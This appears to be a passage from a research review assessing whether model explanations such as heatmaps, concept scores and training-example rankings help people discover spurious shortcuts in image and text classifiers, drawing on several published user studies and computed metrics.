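- **K-SSD** (known spurious signal detection) compares the spurious model's heatmap of the tagged copy with a mask that is bright only on the tag. A high score is good: the heatmap points at the tag.
- **CCM** (cause for concern) compares the two models' heatmaps of the untagged copy. A high score is bad, because a user without a tagged X-ray would see the same thing from a faulty model as from a sound one.
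- **FAM** (false alarm) compares the two models' heatmaps of the tagged copy. A high score is bad, because the clean model looks like the faulty one.
- **FAM-GT** compares the clean model's heatmap of the tagged copy with the mask. A high score is bad here too, since the heatmap points at a tag that the model ignores.

For heatmaps, each comparison uses SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are their scores for the hand X-rays:

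| Measure | Artifact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| K-SSD | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| FAM-GT | tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| FAM | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| CCM | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CCM | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

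### Known artifacts and false alarms

Across the three image collections, K-SSD ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Adebayo and colleagues report that results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. So far, this fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a distinct mark but do badly with a change that has no sharp outline.

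The false-alarm scores make the success with the tag look much smaller. On the hand X-rays, the gradient heatmap's score for matching the tag mask was 0.65 for a spurious model and 0.56 for a clean one, a gap of only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the clean models scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious models. Across the twelve combinations of method and image collection, the spurious models' advantage ranged from −0.05 to 0.21.

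A bright patch on the tag may therefore show that networks in general respond strongly to the tag, rather than that this network relies on it. Guided backpropagation had both the highest K-SSD for the tag and the highest FAM-GT in all three collections. One likely reason is that methods of its type produce nearly the same heatmap after a network's higher layers are reset, as the 2020 study found, so much of what they show can't depend on what the network has learned to do with the image.

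This matters for confirmation as well as discovery. Even when an engineer already suspects the tag and checks a tagged X-ray, a bright tag in the heatmap is still weak evidence that the model relies on it. She would get better evidence by comparing the heatmap with one from a model she knows to be clean, if she has one, or by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and checking whether the predictions change.

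### Unknown artifacts

CCM is the measure that bears on discovery, and it is the hardest to interpret. When the planted artifact was a tag, CCM was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, meaning that the heatmaps of untagged images looked much the same for faulty and sound models. Adebayo and colleagues warn about this similarity. By their own rule of thumb, the other three methods showed only weak similarity, at 0.32 to 0.42, so the two models' heatmaps looked rather different. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag.

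The conclusion may be right, but these scores can't establish it without a comparison between two clean models, because networks trained from different random starts can have different heatmaps even if neither has a fault. If two clean models also match at about 0.37, the spurious model does not stand out. If they match at 0.8, the tag has changed the heatmaps even of untagged X-rays, and there is a difference for a user to find. The paper does not report this baseline, although the team had five networks for each condition and could have computed it. No later study appears to have repeated the measurements with it.

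The blur scores show how awkward the measure is without it. For the three gradient-based methods other than guided backpropagation, CCM is lower with the blur than with the tag in every collection. Taken literally, the lower scores mean, implausibly, that models with a blur shortcut give a user more cause for concern than models with a tag shortcut.

Even a large difference might not help the engineer, because she has no clean version of her model to compare it with. She would have to recognize that its heatmap of an ordinary knee is wrong without knowing what a correct one looks like.

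Adebayo and colleagues also note that FAM was typically higher than CCM, and infer that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to giving useful warnings. That doesn't follow, because the two scores aren't on a common scale of usefulness. Both measures compare two networks' heatmaps of an X-ray, but the X-ray has a bright tag on it for FAM and none for CCM. A conspicuous tag that both networks respond to will make their heatmaps more alike, which raises FAM.

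### How far to trust the blur results

Adebayo and colleagues loosely call the blur "non-visible" in their 2022 study. They applied it only to the background, and a person who compares a blurred image with the original can see the change. Unlike the tag, the blur has no clear outline and covers a large area. The results are therefore not direct evidence about cues that people can't see, such as whatever in a knee X-ray correlates with eating refried beans. Heatmaps would probably do worse on those cues, but the study did not test this.

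Scoring against the mask may also penalize accurate heatmaps. For the blur, the mask covers the whole background, but a network could detect blur from a few places where an edge ought to be sharp. An accurate heatmap would then highlight only those places and get a low score. Zhou and colleagues' share is less prone to this problem because it counts weight anywhere inside the region, but distributed changes did worse than watermarks on that measure too.

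Two tables in the paper's appendix also appear to conflict. One gives K-SSD scores for the blur on hand X-rays of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.13, in the order of the methods above. The other, for what seems to be the same comparison, gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the matching pair of tables for the tag roughly agree. If the higher scores were correct, heatmaps would have done about as well with the blur as with the tag, at least on hands.

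The lower figures are more likely to be right because they fit the paper's text, the scores for knees and dogs, and Zhou and colleagues' results with other pictures and another measure. However, the exact size of the gap between tag and blur is unreliable.

### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, the TCAV scores showed that the spurious models relied on them and did not suggest that the clean models did. TCAV failed on the blur, even though the researchers supplied blurred images as the concept. A user who suspects a visible artifact therefore seems better off with concepts than with heatmaps.

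To imitate a user who doesn't suspect anything, they left the artifacts out and compared only the ordinary concepts, which for the hands were three groups of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. They found no statistically significant difference between the scores of spurious and clean models for any of the three artifacts. With so few concepts, the test could easily miss a modest shift. But there is no obvious reason why relying on a tag would change a network's score for the wrist, and an engineer looking at a single chart would notice only a large shift.

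For training point ranking, the researchers checked which training images ranked highest for a given test image. When the test image had the artifact, the share of top-ranked images that also had it was higher for the spurious model. This held for all three artifacts. Two other ranking methods gave similar lists, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76. Training examples were the only kind of explanation in the study to reflect the blur, presumably because a list of whole images doesn't have to locate the artifact, though the user still has to see what the images have in common.

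They also checked a common measure of whether such a ranking is sensible, which is the proportion of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. It rose for the faulty model, when one would hope to see it fall. If every pre-puberty hand in the training set has a tag and the model relies on tags, the top-ranked images for a tagged pre-puberty hand will be other pre-puberty hands. An engineer who checked only the classes would therefore trust the spurious model more than the clean one.

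A newer method combines a ranking of training images with heatmaps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep and one other class, with a patch planted in some of the training images. The paper starts from a test picture that the network got wrong and that has no patch, so an ordinary heatmap of that picture can't show the patch. The method scores the pixels of the *training* images for their part in the error, and the patch stands out in those scores. As the proportion of training images with the patch rose, accuracy on sheep fell and the scores on the patch rose.

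This removes one obstacle that the 2022 study identified, since the user no longer needs to pick an image that contains the artifact. She can start from any mistake the model makes, without suspecting an artifact. But the model may make few mistakes on test data that has the same flaw as the training data. The demonstration also used a distinct patch, and the researchers knew what to look for when they read the result.

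Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a method that does not require the user to name a concept. ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a candidate concept for TCAV. It can find the tag only if segmentation isolates it, which happened in 25% of the examples they checked, a low rate for a mark with sharp edges. Segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A group of tag segments might still form from a quarter of the tagged images, so the low rate does not by itself rule out discovery, but the researchers did not report running the rest of the procedure.

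### A program that reads the heatmaps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Shea Cardozo and colleagues dispute the 2022 study, arguing that its measures are nearly impossible to interpret and that explanations contain a good deal of information about unknown artifacts.

For the first objection, they made up heatmaps instead of computing them from a model. The "ideal" heatmaps highlighted a planted stripe exactly when they should, and the "random" ones were pure noise. The ideal and random heatmaps scored 1.000 and 0.965 on K-SSD, 0.991 and 0.996 on CCM, and 0.990 and 0.996 on FAM. Judged by these scores alone, noise would seem nearly as good as a perfect explanation.

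Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score below 0.001, so the calculation must differ in some way. The constants in the SSIM formula are a plausible explanation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the constant c₂ is usually 0.0009. If two unrelated patterns each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the second factor of the formula is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.08), or about 0.01. If they are very faint, with a standard deviation of 0.005, it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00005), or about 0.95, so they count as nearly identical because both are nearly blank.

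The 2022 scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, so they can't all have suffered from this problem. They may still be right, but the objection shows that an SSIM score depends on how one scales the heatmaps, and that a K-SSD of 0.65 means little unless one knows what noise would have scored in the same set-up.

To address the second objection, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a program. They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or faint noise over the whole image. For each artifact they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. They then trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean model, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind with new images. The classifier's accuracy on this test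 is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing gives 50% for any kind of explanation, so the scores for heatmaps and training examples can be compared directly. The classifier scored 51% on the made-up noise heatmaps, as it should.

It did far better on real explanations. These were heatmaps from integrated gradients and concepts from a method that identifies which concepts a network has detected in an image.

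| Artifact | Heatmaps, dSprites | Heatmaps, 3dshapes | Training examples, dSprites | Training examples, 3dshapes | Concepts, dSprites | Concepts, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | 80% | 100% | 89% | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| stripe | 83% | 99.6% | 88% | 87% | 71% | 72% |
| noise | 72% | 98.7% | 80% | 70% | 74% | 57% |

More surprisingly, the classifier identified the model from a dSprites heatmap 84% to 90% of the time when the image belonged to the aligned class but lacked the artifact, which is the situation CCM was meant to capture. On 3dshapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that had no artifact and belonged to another class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps contain no obvious sign that a person could use.

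This is strong evidence that a shortcut can change heatmaps well away from the artifact, which answers the question CCM left open, at least for toy images. It does not show that the classifier discovered an unknown artifact, because the 70 spurious models it learned from had the same stripe artifact as the 30 it was tested on. Its training data included thousands of heatmaps from those 70 models, each labelled as faulty. An engineer in the same position would already have been told about the tag and shown what it does to heatmaps.

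She would also have needed dozens of clean models for the same task to learn the difference. If she could train clean models and know that they were clean, she could use one of them instead.

A fairer test of discovery would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a square or a stripe, then test it on models that rely on noise. If it still did well, spurious models would have some general signature, perhaps because a network that has learned an easy rule relies less on the shapes. The result for unrelated classes on 3dshapes makes this a reasonable hope. But the classifier could equally have learned something specific to one artifact, or to the way the team trained its spurious models to rely on the artifact as much as possible. The paper's three experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

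Accuracy on equal numbers of spurious and clean models also overstates how reliable such a detector's warnings would be when most models are clean. Suppose one model in ten has a shortcut and the classifier is right 72% of the time on both kinds, matching its accuracy for noise on dSprites. Of every 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 252, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. At 98.7% accuracy, close to nine in ten warnings would be correct. In both cases, the warning doesn't identify the feature, so the engineer would still have to find it.

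## A blinded experiment: users told and not told what to look for

Computed scores can't show how people will interpret an explanation. A program can detect differences that no person would notice, and people can overlook even a bright patch that it would score highly. Adebayo and colleagues therefore included an experiment with people in their 2022 study.

### The task and the participants

The 200 participants judged spurious and clean models that sort photographs of dogs into breeds. Most people know something about dogs, whereas a comparable test with X-rays would have required radiologists. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave a reason for their rating. There were four conditions:

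- a SmoothGrad heatmap
- TCAV scores
- a training point ranking
- no explanation, only the model's predictions (the control)

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told the informed group about potential spurious signals but did not tell the blinded group.

The paper calls the participants practitioners, which fits only some of them. When asked about their experience with machine learning, 30 chose "researcher" and 21 "practitioner", while 50 reported major familiarity, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. About half had trained a model. An engineer like the one with the knee X-rays would belong to the more experienced half, but the paper does not report ratings by experience.

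The researchers tested whether the average rating with each explanation differed from the control average. They also ran one-way analyses of variance, which check whether several group averages differ by more than the spread within groups would explain, and Tukey-Kramer tests, which compare groups in pairs while allowing for the number of comparisons. All these tests compare one explanation with another or with none. The paper reports no direct test of informed against blinded participants, even though they were randomly assigned for that comparison.

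These are the median ratings. A dagger marks the results that the paper reports as statistically significant, presumably in comparison with the control:

| Explanation | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Training point ranking | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

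Adebayo and colleagues conclude that blinded participants did not conclusively reject spurious models with any of the explanations. Informed participants conclusively rejected them only with TCAV, where the median was 2.

### An effect short of rejection

The conclusion depends on what counts as rejection, which the paper does not define. It evidently treats a median of 2 as rejection, but not a median of 3. In their 2020 experiment, however, Adebayo and colleagues found medians of 2 with two types of heatmap and did not consider this a convincing rejection. By that standard, no group in the later study clearly rejected a spurious model either.

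An explanation can also have an effect without leading participants to reject a model. Blinded participants gave spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, and all three differences are marked with a dagger. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, counts both studies among those in which heatmaps helped people detect bias, but notes that participants did not fully reject the biased models. That seems a fairer summary than calling the explanations ineffective.

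But the same drop from 4 to 3 means different things for different explanations. With training point rankings, blinded participants also gave clean models a 3. The rankings apparently made them more cautious about every model, which would not help them find the faulty one. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they still gave clean models a 4 and gave only spurious models a 3. This is the experiment's best evidence for discovery. If those medians are representative, participants noticed something about the faulty models that they had not been told to look for.

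A better control would have strengthened this evidence. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people tried to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw no explanations. Another saw heatmaps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the picture, which carried no information about the classifier, to test whether merely having something extra to look at changes people's answers. These heatmaps made people's predictions worse. The 2022 study had no such group, so its training point rankings may have lowered ratings simply because they were hard to interpret. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the SmoothGrad and TCAV results, because it should have lowered the ratings of clean models too.

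### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell faint signals from noise. The theory separates two reasons why someone might reject more spurious models. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

Suppose that every model leaves a participant with some level of suspicion. The level varies from model to model, but it is higher on average for spurious models than for clean ones. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. (In the impossibility theorem, the same word meant the chance of being right when the output depends on a feature.) The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the participant rejects a model. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of model, then:

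d′ = z(share of spurious models rejected) − z(share of clean models rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Take an invented participant who rejects 50% of spurious models and 16% of clean ones. After a warning about spurious features, she rejects 84% of the spurious models. The warning could have had either of two effects:

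| | Spurious models rejected | Clean models rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| After, with a lower threshold | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| After, with higher sensitivity | 84% | 16% | 2 |

If the warning only lowers a user's threshold for calling a model spurious, she becomes more suspicious of every model but no better at telling spurious models from clean ones. Her verdicts on spurious models are the same as if the warning had made her better at telling them apart, so we can tell which effect it had only from her verdicts on clean models.

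### What being told changed

With TCAV, informed participants gave spurious models a median rating of 2, compared with 3 from blinded participants. But their median rating for clean models was also one point lower, at 3 compared with 4. A lower threshold for rating any model poorly could explain both differences. With SmoothGrad and training point rankings, the medians were the same in both groups.

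The gap between clean and spurious models was therefore the same in both groups, at one point with SmoothGrad or TCAV and zero with training point rankings. By this measure, the experiment does not show that being told what to look for helps people use explanations to tell faulty models from sound ones.

In the control condition, which had no explanations, blinded participants gave both kinds of model a median rating of 4. Informed participants gave clean models a 3 and spurious models a 4, so they preferred the faulty ones. Compared with these baselines, all three explanations helped the informed group one point more than they helped the blinded group. This advantage would disappear if the informed control group's median for clean models had been 4 instead of 3.

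Participants may have preferred the faulty model because it made fewer visible mistakes. In the 2020 experiment, the dog classifier that had learned to recognise breeds by planted backgrounds was right on 99.1% of test images with those backgrounds, while the normal model was right on 91.0% of ordinary images (Adebayo, 2022, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*). The 2022 study planted its artifacts in only one class, so any advantage in accuracy was probably smaller, but people who see only pictures and predicted breeds have little to judge a model by except its mistakes.

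Medians on a five-point scale are not enough to tell whether the warning improved discrimination or only increased suspicion, because they can hide large differences in ratings and exaggerate small ones. If 13 people rate one model 3 and 12 rate it 5, while 12 people rate another model 1 and 13 rate it 3, both medians are 3, although the averages are about 4 and 2. If 13 people rate a model 4 and 12 rate it 2, the median is 4, but it drops to 2 if one person switches from 4 to 2.

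One person could matter that much because the groups may have been small. The paper does not report how many ratings each median is based on. Dividing 200 people equally between two groups and four conditions would give 25 per combination, though some participants may have contributed to several. With 25 independent ratings per median and a standard deviation of one point, two averages would have to differ by about 0.55 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Showing that telling users what to look for widens the gap between clean and spurious models requires comparing two such differences, which raises the threshold to about 0.8 points.

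The full set of ratings would give a better answer. The researchers could use it to calculate the AUC, which here is how often a random rating of a spurious model is lower than a random rating of a clean one, counting ties as half. Unlike the share of rejected models, the AUC does not depend on participants' cutoff for an acceptable model. Comparing the two groups' AUCs would show whether informed participants were better at telling the models apart, but the published box plots are not detailed enough to calculate them.

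Experimenters can also measure sensitivity directly by asking for a verdict on each item. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants marked the words in news texts that they considered biased, and their average d′ was 1.08. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, this means marking about 71% of the biased words and 29% of the others. d′ accounts for wrongly marked words, so the researchers could check whether a visual aid improved people's judgement or merely led them to mark more words.

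### Why TCAV may have worked best

One plausible reason TCAV in particular would help people who know about an artifact is that a TCAV chart can have a bar labelled with the artifact's name, while a heatmap shows a bright area that they have to interpret. Experiments with other kinds of chart suggest that being explicit helps, but only a little. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), charts that stated the direction and size of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, raised perceived bias by 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26. Lower trust in a biased model is welcome, but it is evidence of better judgement only if trust in fair models does not also fall.

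Warning engineers that models sometimes use spurious features may help little without a model explanation. In the 2022 control condition, the median for spurious models was 4 whether or not participants had been warned, though the paper does not describe how specific the warning was. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a similar result from an experiment on gender bias. Telling participants that a model was biased did not significantly change how fair they considered its decisions. When the bias came from a proxy, a feature correlated with gender, they judged the model less fair once the researchers had also disclosed the correlation.

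### Clean models and false alarms

The median rating for clean models was 3 in four of the eight combinations of group and condition. These were training point rankings in both groups, and TCAV and the no-explanation condition in the informed group. A 3 is not a rejection, and no median for a clean model was as low as 2, but at least half the participants in each of these four combinations did not favour deploying a sound model.

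The informed control group had no explanation to mislead them, so the warning itself probably caused their doubts. Computed measures such as FAM cannot detect this effect, because they compare explanations rather than people's verdicts. TCAV scores gave no false alarms about clean models in the computed tests, yet informed participants given TCAV rated such models only 3.

Like the program that read heatmaps, human reviewers can raise mostly false alarms when most models are sound. Suppose a hospital group reviews 1,000 models, of which 100 rely on a shortcut, and the reviewers flag 70% of the faulty models and 40% of the clean ones. They flag 70 faulty models and 360 clean ones, so only about 16% of the flagged models are faulty. Of the 570 models that pass, 30 are faulty, or about 5%. The review is somewhat informative, since the chance that a model is faulty rises from 10% to 16% if it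 is flagged and falls to 5% if it passes, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to discard a model.

Raising the threshold helps only somewhat. If the reviewers flag just 10% of clean models and their sensitivity (d′) stays at 0.8, they catch only about 31 of the 100 spurious models and wrongly flag 90 clean ones, so about a quarter of their flags are correct. If they could catch 70 spurious models while still flagging only 90 clean ones, 44% of their flags would be correct, but that would take a d′ of about 1.8.

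A false alarm does less harm when the reviewer names the feature she suspects, such as the hospital tag, because a colleague can test for it directly. If she only gives the model a low rating, the hospital has to repeat the search or give up a model that is probably sound.

### What the ratings leave open

A deployment rating measures discovery only indirectly. A participant could give a low rating because a breed was wrong or because a chart was confusing. Another could notice the artifact and still give a 4 because the model got the breeds right. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, which might have shown how many had found the artifact, but the paper does not report those reasons. A direct test of discovery would ask people to name the feature they suspect and check their answers against the planted artifact.

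The paper also does not specify which artifact participants encountered, although its summary reports success for TCAV only with visible ones. Nor does it state whether the images they saw contained the artifact. If they did, the researchers had already chosen the right images, which is the choice an engineer is most likely to get wrong, so the blinded group had an easier task than an engineer would. Their failure to reject the spurious models would then be more discouraging than it looks.

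For TCAV, the missing detail affects what the experiment tested. If both groups saw a bar for the planted artifact, the chart named the feature for the blinded participants, so they didn't need to think of it themselves. If neither group saw such a bar, informed participants had no direct way to confirm their suspicion, and their median of 2 probably reflects the warning. If only the informed group saw it, the groups differed in their charts as well as in what they knew.

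The design may also have allowed comparisons that the engineer, who has only one model, cannot make in practice. Some factors varied between participants and others within them, so the same person may have rated both a clean and a spurious model. Seeing the two charts one after the other would make an odd one easier to spot.

Dog breeds are also a limited substitute for medical images. A radiologist knows which parts of a knee matter and might find a bright hospital tag more suspicious than a layperson would find a tag in a photograph of a beagle, or she might be so used to tags that she ignores them. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

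### Work since 2022

No known study from 2023 to 2026 replicates the blinded comparison, although one could exist in a less accessible venue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, the direct reply to the study, tested a program instead of people. The closest later experiments test other things, such as whether people notice unfairness or can predict a model's output.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) is closer to the engineer's situation because its participants were familiar with machine learning. They used heatmaps to choose between models and to predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. The heatmaps did not measurably improve their performance, but the sample was too small to detect very small improvements. The paper lists spurious correlations among the problems for which researchers had not yet tested whether feature attribution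 helps people.

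## Other experiments in which people searched for hidden biases

Several other experiments have asked people to judge or describe a model with a hidden fault. None compares informed with blinded participants, but some compare showing people explanations with showing them only a set of pictures and the model's predictions. If people find the fault just as often without the explanations, the explanations didn't help them find it.

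### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the best-known success and introduces the explanation method LIME. To explain a prediction about a picture, LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random sets of them, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to those changes and shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

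Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the questions again.

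| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The questions did not mention snow, so the students had to think of it themselves. The increase in how many mentioned it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where two students stopped mentioning snow and fifteen started, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The drop in trust is less certain. If ten students lost trust and three gained it, a split that uneven would occur by chance 9% of the time.

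But the experiment had no control group that looked at the same ten pictures twice without explanations. A second look gives people more time, and being asked the same question again suggests that their first answer was incomplete. Some of the fifteen students who missed the snow at first might have noticed it anyway. The explanations probably still caused much of the increase, because it was large and they highlighted the part of the picture that mattered.

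The choice of pictures also helped the students notice the bias. All ten predictions fit the rule that snow means wolf, and the two mistakes were the only pictures that showed a husky in snow or a wolf without snow. Twelve students worked out the rule from the predictions alone, and 17 distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanation. If every wolf in an engineer's test set stands in snow, she will not see such mistakes.

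### Words that do not belong

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people who were not machine learning experts. Two classifiers sorted posts from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The first learned from the original posts, which contained author names and other header information that predicted the label. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of websites about the same subjects. The researchers removed many of these words from the second classifier's training data, and it was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the websites.

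Crowd workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each explanation was limited to six posts and six words per post. The workers were good at picking the cleaned-up classifier, even though the other had higher held-out accuracy. They did better when an algorithm chose varied posts that covered the classifier's most important words than when the posts were chosen at random.

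In another task, workers saw explanations of only the worse classifier and marked words to delete. After three rounds of deleting and retraining, its accuracy on the websites had improved. Each round took workers 3.6 minutes on average. They largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the about 200 deleted words, 174 were each picked by at least half the workers.

This is good evidence for discovery, because nobody had planted the words or told the workers which ones to look for. But the last steps of discovery are much easier with text. When an explanation highlights an author's name, the feature is already in words, and a worker with a basic knowledge of religion can tell that a name is no reason to call a post atheist. In an X-ray, a feature such as brightness isn't already labelled. The experiment also compared LIME with another explanation method, so it can't show how workers would have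 done with only the posts and predictions.

Ribeiro and colleagues had first run a version with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to the data and had a program choose between two classifiers based on their explanations. The program treated every artificial feature it came across as untrustworthy, so it didn't have to recognise that a feature was spurious, which is the step blinded users find hardest.

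### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In their 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues had people rate dog classifiers. The spurious model had learned from pictures in which each of ten breeds had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and sand dunes for Newfoundlands. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and one type of heatmap.

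| Rating from 1 to 5 | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal model, average | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious model, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Spurious model, average | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

The average rating was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower for the spurious model with gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, but slightly higher with integrated gradients.

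The experiment had no condition without heatmaps, so something else could explain the low ratings. The researchers also tested the spurious model on pictures with the planted backgrounds, and participants may have marked it down because a dog pasted onto a highway looks odd. The result for integrated gradients suggests that this was not the whole reason. If the pictures alone had lowered the ratings, ratings should have dropped with that method too, since the normal model's average of 2.81 left room for a drop.

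Participants also had more guidance than the task itself provided. After each rating, they could choose from four ready-made reasons, including whether the heatmap had highlighted the part of the image they expected. Each participant answered 22 questions, so they soon had reason to compare the heatmaps with their expectations, even though nobody had mentioned backgrounds.

Participants were far more decisive about a model trained on random labels, whose median ratings were 1, 2 and 1. Most gave its wrong predictions as the reason. The spurious model usually predicted the right breed, and many participants seemed unsure how much its odd heatmaps should count against it.

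Their uncertainty makes it hard to tell from the ratings whether people discovered the bias. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone who gave the dog classifier a 3 may therefore have noticed the backgrounds and decided they didn't matter.

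### Toy animals with hidden biases

Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features a model used, instead of collecting ratings. Their pictures came from the generator in *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), which was built for such experiments. It draws two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in whether one pair of limbs points inwards or outwards. Researchers can link the colour, rotation or shape of the blocks to one of the animals, and participants have no preconceptions about how a computer should recognise either animal.

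In the pilot, Schuessler and colleagues gave 30 people a grid of 150 pictures, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured each animal, without heatmaps or other generated explanations. Participants then rated how plausible several hypotheses about the classifier were. 83% confirmed that it used the position of the limbs, which is the real difference between the animals. Only 43% identified the planted colour bias and 47% the rotation bias, although the list of hypotheses named both.

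The main study tested whether explanations could do better than such a grid. Sixt and colleagues planted one bias in the animals' colour and another in the shape of the blocks. They checked the trained network by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the limbs reversed 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant, along with posture.

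They tested two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual is an altered version of a picture that shows what would change the model's output. The network in this study was invertible, which means that it could turn its internal numbers back into a picture. For a picture x with internal numbers z = φ(x), the output was a weighted sum, wᵀz + b. Moving z in the direction of the weights gives the counterfactual:

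counterfactual = φ⁻¹(z + αw), which changes the output by α wᵀw

As α increases, the picture gradually turns from one animal into the other, and any feature the network uses should change along the way. Participants saw rows of these pictures.

The other kind of explanation was a set of concepts that a program extracted from the network's internal numbers. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't need the user to supply examples. Each concept appeared as a row of pictures with certain regions highlighted.

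The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 240 people to the counterfactuals, the concepts or a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. Participants watched training videos and passed comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. After exclusions for poor or confused answers, 192 people remained, with these shares of correct answers:

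| Attribute | Grid of predictions | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concepts did much worse than the grid and worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Colour, shape and limbs all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal does not show which of them matters. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and were confused when it wasn't.

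Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid overall. They did help people find the colour bias, the harder of the two planted biases, though Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered the comparisons of single attributes. They also led to more false alarms about the background. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and of 21 people who wrote that they had noticed this, 12 concluded that the network relied on the background.

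Whether sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group percentages, is higher with the grid or with counterfactuals depends on which irrelevant attributes the researchers listed. With the grid, 59% of people called colour relevant and 4% called the background relevant, for a d′ of about 2.0. With counterfactuals, 82% and 21% did, for a d′ of 1.7. On this comparison, people with counterfactuals were more willing to call an attribute relevant, but no better at telling the two apart. Averaging the false alarms for background and posture, however, gives a higher d′ for counterfactuals (1.6) than for the grid (1.2).

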